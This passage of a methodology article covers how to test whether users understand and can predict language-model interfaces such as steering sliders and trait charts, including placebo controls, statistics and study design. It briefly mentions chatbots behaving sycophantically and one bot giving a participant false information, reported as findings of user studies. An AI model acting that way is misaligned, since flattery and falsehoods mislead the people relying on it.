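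One likely reason is that people often expect the model to stick to its first answer. Across Hong and Roth's full set of questions, that expectation would be right about 65% of the time for added facts but only 47% for reversed assumptions. Even so, 36% is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that participants shared a wrong idea about how the model handles a reversed assumption.

In a test of a slider, easy questions can hide the difference between a good design and a bad one, and so can awkward cases that people get wrong with any design. A better test mixes easy and awkward questions and reports the results for each kind separately.

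The reasons participants gave help explain the scores. They did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the altered question. When the alteration changed a condition the explanation didn't mention, they were often unsure. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant saw that an explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

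Mayne and colleagues describe three problems with altered questions. Changing only one thing may test too little. Random or unrestricted edits can produce nonsense, as in one of Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". If the altered question is too far from the original, people need facts that the explanation doesn't contain to predict the answer. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. To predict whether the same model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, you have to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

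Their solution was to pair real records that differ in at most two respects, such as two patients of different ages. A team testing the formality slider could similarly pair real requests, for example two emails about the same late payment, one to a friend and one to a landlord.

Predictions can also improve because the predictor learned about the subject matter rather than the model. In a follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model as the predictor, gave it one model's step-by-step reasoning, and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and predictions of the other models by 18 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama 3 in particular.

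A team can run a similar check on people by scoring their predictions against the answer key for a different formality slider, such as one built on another model. If the two sliders behave differently but the predictions fit both equally well, people have learned what formality sliders generally do, or already knew it.

### Learning the system or reading the screen

Test questions should use held-out items, which participants haven't seen while learning. Otherwise, someone who has watched an email change between 0 and 50 on the slider can answer a question about that email from memory. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same cases for explaining and testing. A familiar request at a new setting tests whether people can fill in the gaps between settings they have tried, while a new request tests whether they have learned something about the slider in general. It makes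 sense to score these separately.

People also improve because they have taken the test before. A question about whether emails get longer at 100 can lead participants to watch the length, so testing them before they use the slider can change what they learn from it. Researchers can write two matched sets of questions and give each set first to half the participants. They can also skip the early test for some people and see whether those people do worse at the end.

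The sycophancy study guarded against people carrying answers over from one debugging task to the next. Both tasks used the same 12 statements, but eight of them were true for one task and false for the other, so anyone who repeated their correct answers from the first task would have got only four right in the second. People could still carry answers over within each task, because they took the same quiz before and after using the chatbot.

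The 246-person study used a control group to account for practice. Everyone had two sessions with a chatbot, the first without the chart of readings. In the second, about a third still had no chart, so their scores also reflected any benefit of practice. Karny and colleagues compared the groups only on the second session and used the first to adjust for each person's starting ability.

A control group doesn't remove the advantage of having the chart on screen while predicting, and Karny and colleagues say this task served mainly to check that people understood the chart. Someone can read the chart correctly without being able to predict the system's behavior unaided.

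To tell whether people have learned how the system behaves, the team can test them three times: with the interface, immediately after taking it away, and a week later without it. Suppose people who have never used the interface have an average calibration error of 2.1 on these questions, and users have an error of 0.8 with the display on. If users' error is 1.0 immediately after losing the display and 1.2 a week later, they have learned how the system behaves and remembered most of it. If their error jumps to 2.0 as soon as they lose the display, they were reading the answers off the screen. Taking away a slider also prevents people from trying a setting before they answer.

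If the display is always there and accurate, people may not need to remember anything, so reading off the screen isn't always a failure. Remembering matters more if they also use the system through an app that has no display, or if the display is sometimes wrong and they need to notice.

Studies are rarely long enough to show whether users' understanding lasts. Karny and colleagues' participants finished in about 35 minutes, and the sycophancy experiment took at most 90, so neither could measure what people remembered a week later. A delayed test costs little to run online, but the team has to keep the system unchanged in the meantime or make a new answer key. The team should also compare scores only for people who take both tests, since those who found the slider confusing may be less likely to return.

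## What trust, liking and reduced effort do and do not show

Prediction tests take work because they need an answer key, held-out items and a scoring rule. Many user studies of these interfaces instead use self-report measures, which are people's ratings of their own experience, such as trust, effort or how helpful a display seemed. In the *Neural Transparency* study, people who saw a chart of their chatbot's traits trusted it more. In the DimSteer study, writers found sliders much less effort than typing instructions. Neither study tested whether the interface helped people predict what the system would do.

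### A chart that people liked

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 US adults for *Neural Transparency* through Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. They rated their confidence in predicting its unintended behaviour, predicted its traits, and said how much they trusted it. Then 42 clicked a button and saw a chart of the trait readings for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the bot and could change the prompt. Afterwards they rated their confidence and trust again.

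Participants could partly predict what their prompts would do. For each of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, people who predicted more of the trait tended to get a higher reading, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But the average prediction was too high or too low for eleven of the fifteen. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less serious and sycophantic, than the chart showed.

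The figure "eleven of fifteen" overstates the problem because it counts some errors twice. Each participant gave only eight ratings, each on a scale from one trait to its opposite, such as serious to funny. The researchers split every scale into two traits and tested them separately. If participants expected a funnier chatbot than the chart showed, that counted as two errors, one for "funny" and one for "serious". Errors about formality and sycophancy also counted twice.

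The size of the errors is also uncertain. The researchers say the predictions may have looked too extreme because the scale had only five steps on each side of the middle. The top of the chart's scale here came from prompts that Claude wrote to express each trait as strongly as possible, and, as in the follow-up study, a participant's top rating may have meant something different.

The main limitation for judging the chart is that participants made predictions only before they saw it, so the study can't show whether it made their predictions more accurate. The paper reports no evidence that the chart helped people anticipate unintended behaviour, but that conclusion is based on people's ratings of their own ability, which were similar in the two groups. Those ratings could have stayed the same even if the chart had made people's predictions much more or less accurate.

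The people who saw the chart liked it, rating it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. They also trusted their chatbot more than the other group did, at 5.60 against 5.13 out of 7 (d = 0.46, p = .042).

People with the chart used the chatbot in much the same way as people without it. They wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, against 1.58 in the group without the chart, and sent slightly fewer messages. The final chatbots had similar trait readings, and both groups were about equally happy with the character they had made. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot, and that people may need several sessions before a chart changes how they work.

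Alternatively, the chart may have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. With 80 people in two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and it will often miss smaller ones. The 95% interval for the difference in prompts runs from about 0.4 fewer to 0.5 more. The average participant revised their prompt only about 0.6 times, so these data can't rule out a large increase.

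Higher trust is also hard to count as a success. If both groups built similar chatbots, the extra trust was not a response to a better chatbot. Nobody measured how reliable the chatbots were, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and then got false information from the bot. The chart helped in that case if it made the person trust the bot less. A good display should raise trust in reliable chatbots and lower it in unreliable ones, so a team that uses trust as a measure needs to test both kinds.

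### One significant result in ten

There is also reason to doubt that the chart raised trust at all. The researchers compared the two groups on ten questionnaire measures, and the trust rating after the chat was the only one with a p-value below .05:

| | Before the chart | After the chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in predicting unintended behaviour | .395 | .525 | .159 |
| Confidence in predicting negative behaviour | .771 | .440 | .543 |
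| Trust | .193 | **.042** | .437 |
| Got the character they wanted | | .315 | |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the chart has no effect. A researcher who treats anything below .05 as a finding will therefore be fooled in one comparison out of 20 when there is nothing to find. The risk grows with the number of comparisons:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

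For k = 10 independent comparisons, this is 40%.

That figure is only a rough guide. The ten comparisons aren't independent, because each change is calculated from the ratings before and after. Three of the comparisons took place before anyone had seen the chart. The other seven would give a 30% risk if they were independent, and less if they are related. But the researchers also compared the groups on messages, revisions and trait readings, which adds to the risk.

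The simplest way to correct for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold is .005 for ten comparisons and .0125 for only the four ratings after the chat. The correction is strict when measures are related, but the trust result misses both thresholds by a wide margin. Nine of the eleven prediction errors pass the threshold for fifteen comparisons, about .003. The study is therefore much better evidence that people's predictions disagreed with the chart than that the chart raised their trust.

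The reported statistics also imply that the group about to see the chart already trusted its chatbots more, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Karny and colleagues attribute the later difference in trust to the chart because the starting difference wasn't significant, but a real difference can be too small to detect with 80 people. Much of the final gap of 0.46 may therefore have been there from the beginning, which would explain why the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups.

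Karny and colleagues report nearly the opposite result from the larger follow-up study. Trust rose by 0.27 points among people who had no chart, but not among people who had one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right, but a team shouldn't assume that a display of readings will make people trust a chatbot more.

A team can avoid most of these problems by naming one main measure before collecting data. For an interface meant to improve understanding, that measure should be a prediction score. The team can still report the other ratings as leads for a later study.

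### Sliders that felt easier

Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise drafts with two interfaces that ran the same model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one, participants typed instructions in a chat. In the other, they moved DimSteer's automatically discovered sliders, which they were told to rely on. Half started with the chat and half with the sliders. The five tasks were to revise descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, two workplace messages and a piece the participant chose. The table gives the average time and medians for the other measures.

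| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" (1–7) | 5 | 6 |
| Time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants rated the sliders lower for mental demand and frustration, and 15 rated them lower for effort. These ratings are convincing even from so few people, especially since the logs show that all 16 finished their slider tasks faster on average, although they typically made more revisions.

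It is less clear whether people produced equally good drafts with less effort. Their ratings of their own success were no different, but nobody else judged the drafts, so some may have settled for worse text without noticing. The sliders also left people with less to decide. Someone who types instructions has to work out what is wrong with a draft and put it into words, while someone with sliders picks from up to three changes that the system proposes. Mallavarapu and Gu see this as the point of the design, because people can recognize a good change more easily than they can think of one. That seems right, but picking from proposed changes would reduce effort even if the sliders did something slightly different from what their labels described.

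When participants compared the two interfaces directly, 14 of the 16 said that the sliders took less effort, but only nine felt more in control of the text with them. The other seven felt more in control when typing. With only 16 people, this split is compatible with anything from 30% to 80% of writers feeling more in control with sliders. When Mallavarapu and Gu asked which interface participants would rather use for their own writing, eight chose the sliders and eight chose typing. People who preferred typing valued being able to explain exactly what they wanted.

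Three ratings came closer to measuring understanding. Participants mostly agreed that the labels accurately described what the sliders did (median 5 out of 7) and that the text changed in the way they expected (also 5). They were less sure that the sliders changed only what their labels described, and the median of 4.5 was not significantly above the neutral rating of 4 (p = .074).

Agreement with "The text changed in the way I expected" does not show that participants could predict what the system would do. They rated the statement after finishing all the tasks, when they had already seen the results, and nobody had written down what they expected. Someone who wrongly thinks that "Urgency" also shortens the message, and who gets two short messages by chance, will agree with the statement. No measure in the study compared a prediction with what the system did.

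Ratings like these can also depend heavily on how people are asked. Fifteen of the 16 participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same style changes in a prompt. In a small side study, Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people lists of slider labels for the same four shared tasks. These people thought they would have come up with 52% of the DimSteer labels themselves, and they called 81% useful without having used the sliders.

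### Why people overrate their understanding

If a team asks people how well they understand the slider, there is reason not to rely on the answer. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic evidence, a set of experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). They taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

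People rated their understanding of a mechanism higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Knowing how to operate a device can feel like knowing how it works. Sliders are among the easiest on-screen controls to use, so people are especially likely to make this mistake with them.

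People may overestimate their understanding more when the information is close at hand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know things they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. A chart that is always visible might have the same effect, and users would find out how little they had learned only when it was taken away.

The experiment isn't a perfect match for sliders, though. Users can predict what a slider will do without knowing the mechanism, which is closer to knowing a procedure, and people overestimated their knowledge of procedures less. The illusion of explanatory depth is a reason to distrust ratings of understanding, but it doesn't show how far off they will be for a slider. A team can easily find out by asking people to rate their understanding, having them answer a few prediction questions, showing them the correct answers, and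 asking for the rating again. If it drops from 6 to 4, the first rating was too high.

### When people prefer the worse design

Ratings can also favour the wrong design. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. People had help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Its answers came with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

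The researchers ran two experiments. In one, 183 people were shown the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people made the decision themselves with the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them saw explanations of both types.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanations people trusted more | Pictures (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
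| Which AI people preferred | Pictures (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy with pictures / ingredients | 64% / 64% | 78% / 81% when the AI was right, 63% / 48% when it was wrong |

People who made the decisions preferred the ingredient lists but accepted more of the AI's mistakes when using them. A designer who chose by trust or preference would have picked the explanation that helped people less in catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more thought, so people skipped it and relied on the recommendation.

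Misleading explanations can greatly increase trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when the explanations hid its bias than when they revealed it.

The first experiment also challenges prediction tests. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, so the prediction scores did not reveal the difference that appeared when people made decisions. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that predicting an AI is a proxy for the real task. Predicting forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when they are busy with something else.

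Their participants made each prediction with the explanation on the screen, so the task mostly tested whether they could use the explanation. This only partly answers the objection, because someone may be able to predict a chatbot's sycophancy when a researcher asks, and never think about it while planning a holiday. If a display is supposed to help people decide when to rely on an answer, the team should test those decisions as well as the predictions. For a slider, the target task from the formative sessions already comes close to real use.

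The researchers also had 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the pictures, as people had in the prediction experiment. Talking through the task probably made them look at the explanations more carefully. Preference ratings given after a think-aloud session may therefore not predict well what people will prefer at home.

### Sliders that do nothing

A placebo control is a slider or display that looks real but has no systematic connection to the system. It is a good way to check how much of a rating comes from the label and the user's expectations. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They also often took responsibility when a control did something unexpected, even if it worked at random. A lack of complaints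 is therefore weak evidence that a slider works.

The effect of placebo sliders on satisfaction now looks much smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had one that showed a random selection. The rest had either no slider or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the 2018 study, the placebo slider had added about one point.

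Hsu and colleagues suggest that the 2018 slider may not have been a pure placebo. That feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave people more to read, even though the selection was random. In the 2025 version, people could scroll down for more posts.

Only about three in ten people used the sliders. Among those who used the placebo slider, which did nothing, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of the working slider was no larger, though these estimates are uncertain.

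People aren't always fooled by controls that do nothing. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really helped. But many of these choices were between things like lottery tickets, where the choice fairly obviously makes no difference. When a chatbot rewrites an email, people can nearly always find something in the new version that fits the control's label. Hsu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people judged an "emotion meter" for their writing to be accurate, although its readings were random.

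Mallavarapu and Gu's study had no placebo slider. The drop in effort is probably too large to be explained by participants' expectations, and the shorter task times also suggest that it was real. The ratings of label accuracy and of whether the text changed as expected are weaker evidence, because a placebo slider might have scored nearly as well.

A placebo steering slider is easy to build because a language model gives a different reply each time. Whenever the user moves the slider, the software generates a new reply at a strength of 0. The text changes, and people know from the label what change to look for. If they rate the real slider 5 for changing the text as expected and the placebo 4.8, the rating mostly reflects the label's influence. A team can also push the activations in a random direction by the same amount, to test whether people can tell the labelled change from any other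 change of that size. For a chart, the placebo could be the readings from someone else's conversation. In each case, the researchers should tell participants afterwards what they were shown.

### What ratings are good for

Only the user can say how much work an interface feels like. An exhausting interface will fail even if people understand it perfectly, and a prediction test won't measure how tiring it is. Ratings of effort are most convincing when they agree with the logs, as they did for DimSteer.

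Ratings can also show whether people would use something, if the question is specific. In a paid half-hour study of something new, people can easily say yes to "Would you like to see this again?" Asking DimSteer's participants about their own writing was more informative, because they split evenly even though nearly all of them agreed that the sliders took less effort. If the team can run the study for a few weeks, it can count how often people open the display.

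Some reactions matter whether or not the user understands the system. In the TalkTuner study, some users were uncomfortable with the chatbot's guesses about them, and a team that measured only how well users predicted its behaviour would have missed this. Users who predict the chatbot's behaviour better may well be more uncomfortable with it.

Confidence ratings are much more useful alongside prediction scores, because comparing the two shows overconfidence. In the follow-up study by Karny and colleagues, people without a chart became 0.41 points out of 7 more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although their ratings of its behaviour got no closer to the readings. People with a chart didn't become more confident. Hong and Roth's participants also grew much more confident once they saw a model's explanations, but their accuracy barely changed, so confidence ratings alone would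 have made the explanations look successful.

A simple way to measure overconfidence is to ask people, after a test of 12 predictions, how many they think they got right. Suppose that users of two designs both average 7 correct answers, but users of design A guess on average that they got 10 right, while users of design B guess 7.5. B is probably the better design, because its users have a better idea of when to check the output. It is better to compare the averages for the two designs than individual results. People with the lowest scores will tend to look the most overconfident, partly because some of them were unlucky on the test.

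## Designing the summative test

A team with a finished design and a set of prediction questions can run a summative test. Most of the work comes before the first participant arrives, because a team that chooses its measures after seeing the data can easily pick the ones that favor its design. In their 246-person study, Karny and colleagues made most of these decisions carefully, but they scored participants in a way that makes the main result hard to interpret.

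### The claim and the measure

The team should start with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The chart makes the chatbot more transparent" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, after ten minutes of chatting, lay users who had the chart on screen predict the chatbot's replies to new requests more accurately than those who didn't.

The team also has to decide what result would refute the claim. It is better to base this on the smallest improvement that would justify building the chart, such as 5 more correct predictions in every 100, than on "no significant difference", because a small study can easily miss a real improvement. With that threshold, a 95% interval for the improvement from −3 to 4 would refute the claim, because it lies entirely below 5. An interval from −2 to 12 would leave the question open.

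The team should also name its primary measure at this point. Karny and colleagues chose to compare people's ratings after the chat with the average reading over the conversation.

### What to compare the design with

A good result means different things depending on what the other participants used.

| The new design beats... | This rules out | This leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | That people learn just as much from the replies alone | Whether any extra panel would have helped, by making people pay attention |
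| A static display | That one snapshot is enough | Which part of the new design helped |
| A placebo display | That attention, labels and expectations explain the whole gain | Whether a simpler working display would do as well |

Karny and colleagues compared three groups. The 81 people in the control group saw a list headed "Traits to Monitor", with a definition of each trait but no readings. This was a good choice because otherwise only the other two groups would have known which traits to watch. A second group of 85 saw a chart of the readings for the chatbot's system prompt, which never changed. The remaining 80 saw a chart that updated after every message.

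The updating version also had a panel that plotted a trait's reading at each turn, and cues that pointed out the biggest change, such as the note "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" under the user's message. The researchers tested the new numbers, panel and cues together because they thought it made sense to find out first whether a complete design works. That is reasonable, but if the updating version does better, the test can't show which of the three made the difference.

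The study had no placebo group, so it can't show how much people gain just from having a lively chart beside the chat.

### The same people or different people

A test of understanding usually needs different people for each design, because people remember what they learned from the first design when they use the second. Someone who has learned from the chart that confiding in a chatbot raises its "romantic" reading will still know this when the chart is gone. Separate groups require far more people than having everyone use both designs, which lets the team compare each person with themselves.

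Karny and colleagues got some of the benefits of both approaches. They measured everyone's starting ability in a first session without a chart, then randomly assigned people to the three groups for the second session.

In one session, the chatbot was an assistant instructed to obey the user, and in the other it was a "bold, independent AI" that would play any character. The order was counterbalanced, so some people met the assistant first and others the role-player. With a fixed order, everyone would have had the same persona in the second session, and the comparison between charts would have covered only that persona.

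### The tutorial and the questions

Participants need enough teaching to operate the interface and a check that they understood it. Karny and colleagues showed participants the chatbot's system prompt one sentence at a time, then asked them whether the chatbot had to obey the user. Participants who were given a chart also got a guided introduction to its rings and colours.

The question about obedience tests only whether people read the prompt. To test whether they can read the chart, a team could ask what "toxicity 20%" means and include "one reply in five will be toxic" among the answer choices.

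The team should let people who fail this check repeat the tutorial and keep them in the analysis. The control group has no chart to misread, so excluding people who fail would remove the weakest participants only from the chart groups and make the chart look better than it is.

The tutorial also mustn't give away the answers to the test, so the test should use held-out questions. The 246-person study had no real held-out test. After the chat, participants rated the conversation they had just had. Before the second chat, they rated a persona they hadn't chatted with yet, but people in the chart groups had its chart next to the form.

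### What the 246-person study found

Participants had no chart in the first session. They rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated it again. The table gives their average calibration error. Ratings and readings are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Ratings compared with readings | Assistant | Role-player |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, compared with the start | 0.57 | 0.63 |
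| After the chat, compared with the start | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat, compared with the average | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat, compared with the end | 0.70 | 0.73 |

People's errors were slightly larger after ten minutes with the chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing ordinary replies doesn't help people form an accurate idea of the model's underlying behaviour. Alternatively, people may have judged the replies fairly well, and the readings may measure something else.

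In the second session, people with either chart made smaller errors than people without one. The table shows the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between group averages divided by the typical spread between people. A negative d means the charts, or the updating version, did better.

| Ratings compared with readings | Either chart against no chart | Updating against static |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, compared with the start | −0.49 (p < .001) | Same chart at this point |
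| After the chat, compared with the start | −0.34 (p = .013) | Not significant |
| After the chat, compared with the end | −0.35 (p = .009) | Not significant |
| After the chat, compared with the average (primary) | −0.36 (p = .008) | −0.32 (p = .037) |

The statistics from the first session imply that the standard deviation of errors between people was about 0.17, so a d of −0.36 is a reduction in error of about 0.06. On the participants' scale of −10 to 10, a typical miss of 6.6 points would shrink to about 6.

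The updating chart's benefit on the primary measure appeared mainly with the role-playing persona, whose readings varied more. However, people rated the updating chart as less clear than the static one (d = −0.32, p = .044).

Karny and colleagues also conclude that the charts temper overconfidence, because only people without a chart became significantly more confident that they could predict the chatbot (by 0.41 points out of 7, p = .046). But a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the two changes directly.

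### Scoring people against the chart

Karny and colleagues scored everyone against the chart's own readings, which favours people who could see the chart. This scoring also favours the updating chart over the static one on the primary measure, because the updating group had access to every reading that went into the average, while the static group had seen only the starting values. The updating group could therefore have done better even if the readings were unrelated to how the chatbot behaved.

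Before the second chat, participants who had a chart could see it while they filled in the form, and the correct answers were the numbers it displayed. Copying those numbers would have cut their error almost to zero, but their error fell by only about half a standard deviation, so they weren't simply copying.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether the readings match what the chatbot wrote. One participant with the static chart found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7, although the chart showed it as very slightly empathetic. This careful reader's judgment agreed with the readings they couldn't see, which had dropped to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. P224, however, found the chatbot very kind while the readings showed the opposite.

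Researchers could find out which case is more typical by having independent raters score the conversations without seeing the readings. At three minutes each, one rater could score all 246 conversations from the second session in about 12 hours. Karny and colleagues have put their data online, so another team may be able to do this without new participants. If people with a chart also come closer to the raters' scores, their gain doesn't come only from reading the chart.

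However, readers can judge only what is visible in the text, and the chart is meant to reveal tendencies that one conversation may not show. A better test would hide the chart after the chat and ask people to predict replies to new messages, with questions such as "If a user insists that lightning never strikes the same place twice, how likely is the chatbot to correct them?" The researchers could then generate 50 replies and count the corrections. If people who had used the chart predicted these counts better, they would have learned something about the chatbot. If they did better only at predicting the chart's readings, the study would show that lay users can read the chart, which is useful but a much smaller claim.

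### Testing whether people can reach a target

The primary measure for a control can also be how close people get to a result that the researchers chose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used this measure to test Malleable Prompting, an interface that turns phrases in a user's prompt into sliders, switches and menus (*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, 2026). Someone who asks for "a funny blog post" can turn "funny" into a slider.

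These sliders don't steer activations. For each new word, the software works out how much the phrase changes the model's scores for the possible next words, and the slider multiplies that change by a number from 0 to 3:

new score = score without the phrase + slider × (score with the phrase − score without it)

At 0 the model ignores the phrase, at 1 it treats the phrase normally, and at 3 the effect on the scores is tripled.

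Twelve people who used AI for writing every day did one task with this interface and the other in plain chat with the same model. In each task, they tried to reproduce three target texts as closely as they could. Without a target, people may stop at the first acceptable draft, which makes interfaces hard to compare. Participants could write prompts and use the controls, but they couldn't edit the output. One task was an email about a schedule change, first to a colleague, then to the manager, then to the client. The other was an explanation of language models for three audiences.

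The researchers set the targets in advance, with four criteria for each. The email to the client, for instance, had to be formal, apologetic and in short paragraphs. A blinded rater scored the texts against the criteria, and a second rater reviewed the scores. The average score was 3.61 out of 4 with the new interface and 3.31 with plain chat (p = .036). With 36 texts per interface, that means the texts met 130 of 144 criteria with the new interface and 119 with plain chat.

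This is good evidence that the interface helped a little, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. But plain chat already met 83% of the criteria, which left little room to improve, and harder targets might have shown a larger difference between the interfaces. The study design may also have understated the difference. Zhang and colleagues counterbalanced the order, but the new interface suggests preferences that people hadn't thought of, so someone who used it first could then type those preferences into the plain chat.

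Reaching a target also doesn't require understanding. Participants could generate as many drafts as they liked in 15 minutes, so they could reach one by trial and error. One said that for some qualities, the settings in between meant nothing until they had tried the maximum. Participants rated their understanding of cause and effect at 6.25 out of 7 with the new interface, against 3.25 with plain chat, but the study didn't test whether they were right. Allowing only one draft per target would have tested this, because participants would have had to choose the settings before seeing their effects.

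### How many people

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect that the team wants to detect. For two equal groups, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power), the formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by d squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

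| Effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 64 |
| 0.36 | about 120 |
| 0.32 | about 155 |
| 0.20 | 400 |

Karny and colleagues had 80 to 85 people per group. A study of that size has only about a 54% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.32 between the updating and static charts. The comparison of either chart with no chart had more statistical power because it combined the two chart groups, with about a 76% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36.

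Low power also makes significant effects look too large. With groups of this size, a difference reaches significance only if d is about 0.31 or more. If the true difference were 0.2, the study would usually have missed it, and any significant estimate would have been too high. The 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about 0.01 to 0.63, so 0.32 is an unreliable basis for planning a new study. A study designed to detect 0.2 would need 400 people per group, or 1,200 for three groups. At the $7 that Karny and colleagues paid each participant, payments would total $8,400, compared with about $1,700 in the original study.

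One way to gain statistical power without recruiting more people is to measure participants' starting ability and adjust for it. This multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and second scores. If r is 0.5, the team needs a quarter fewer people. In the 246-person study, this adjustment strengthened the evidence for the updating chart from p = .037 to p = .018.

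Having everyone use both designs reduces the number of participants more. The total is then about 16 × (1 − r) / d², where r is the correlation between a person's scores with the two designs. For a d of 0.36 and an r of 0.5, the team needs about 62 people instead of about 240. If r was also 0.5 in the Malleable Prompting study, its 12 participants gave it at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.8 or larger.

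### Treating the questions as a sample

Researchers often forget that their test questions are a sample of everything people might ask the system, though they usually remember that their participants are a sample of possible users.

Suppose a display improves people's predictions by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across questions. With 12 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 15 / √12, or about 4.3 points, and a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 16.5. Recruiting more people won't narrow this interval, but using 30 questions narrows it to about 2.6 to 13.4. Variation this large between questions is plausible, since the explanations in Hong and Roth's study helped with some kinds of altered question and not with others.

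The usual solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once:

score = overall average + effect of the design + this person + this question + extra effect of the design on this question + chance

An analysis without the fourth and fifth terms treats the test's questions as the only ones that matter, so a result may look significant even though it would disappear with a different set of questions.

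Karny and colleagues combined the six traits into one error score per person and used two personas, so their result covers only those traits and personas. The benefit was concentrated in one persona, which makes it hard to predict the effect of a third. They would have learned more from the same number of participants by using a larger set of personas and showing each person only two.

The same issue arises when each participant produces several results. The spread of scores that Zhang and colleagues report is consistent with counting 36 separate texts per interface, three from each participant. If their significance test also treated these as 36 independent results, the p-value of .036 is probably too small.

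### Preregistration and the pass mark

Preregistering a study means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should include the claim, the primary measure, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the analysis. Fixing the number of participants matters because a team that keeps recruiting until it gets a significant result will eventually get one by chance.

Karny and colleagues say that future replications should preregister. They describe their two main comparisons as planned in advance and give a sensible reason for their primary measure, but without a public record readers have to trust them. Preregistration matters most for the updating chart, which beat the static one on only one of three measures taken after the chat. A sceptic who thinks any of the three could have become the primary measure would divide the significance threshold by three, to about .017,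 and neither of the p-values, .037 and .018, would pass.

The plan should also set a pass mark, because beating plain chat doesn't show that a design is good enough. In the 246-person study, people with a chart were probably still off by about 6 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

A team might pass a slider if at least 70% of lay users answer 10 or more of 12 held-out questions correctly. It then has to decide whether only the observed share or the whole 95% confidence interval must be at least 70%. If 32 of 40 people get 10 or more right, the share is 80% and the interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the slider passes under the first rule and fails under the second. If 34 people do, the interval is about 71% to 93% and the slider passes under both. A team that chooses the rule after seeing that 32 people succeeded will probably choose the first.

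### When the question is whether anyone makes a serious mistake

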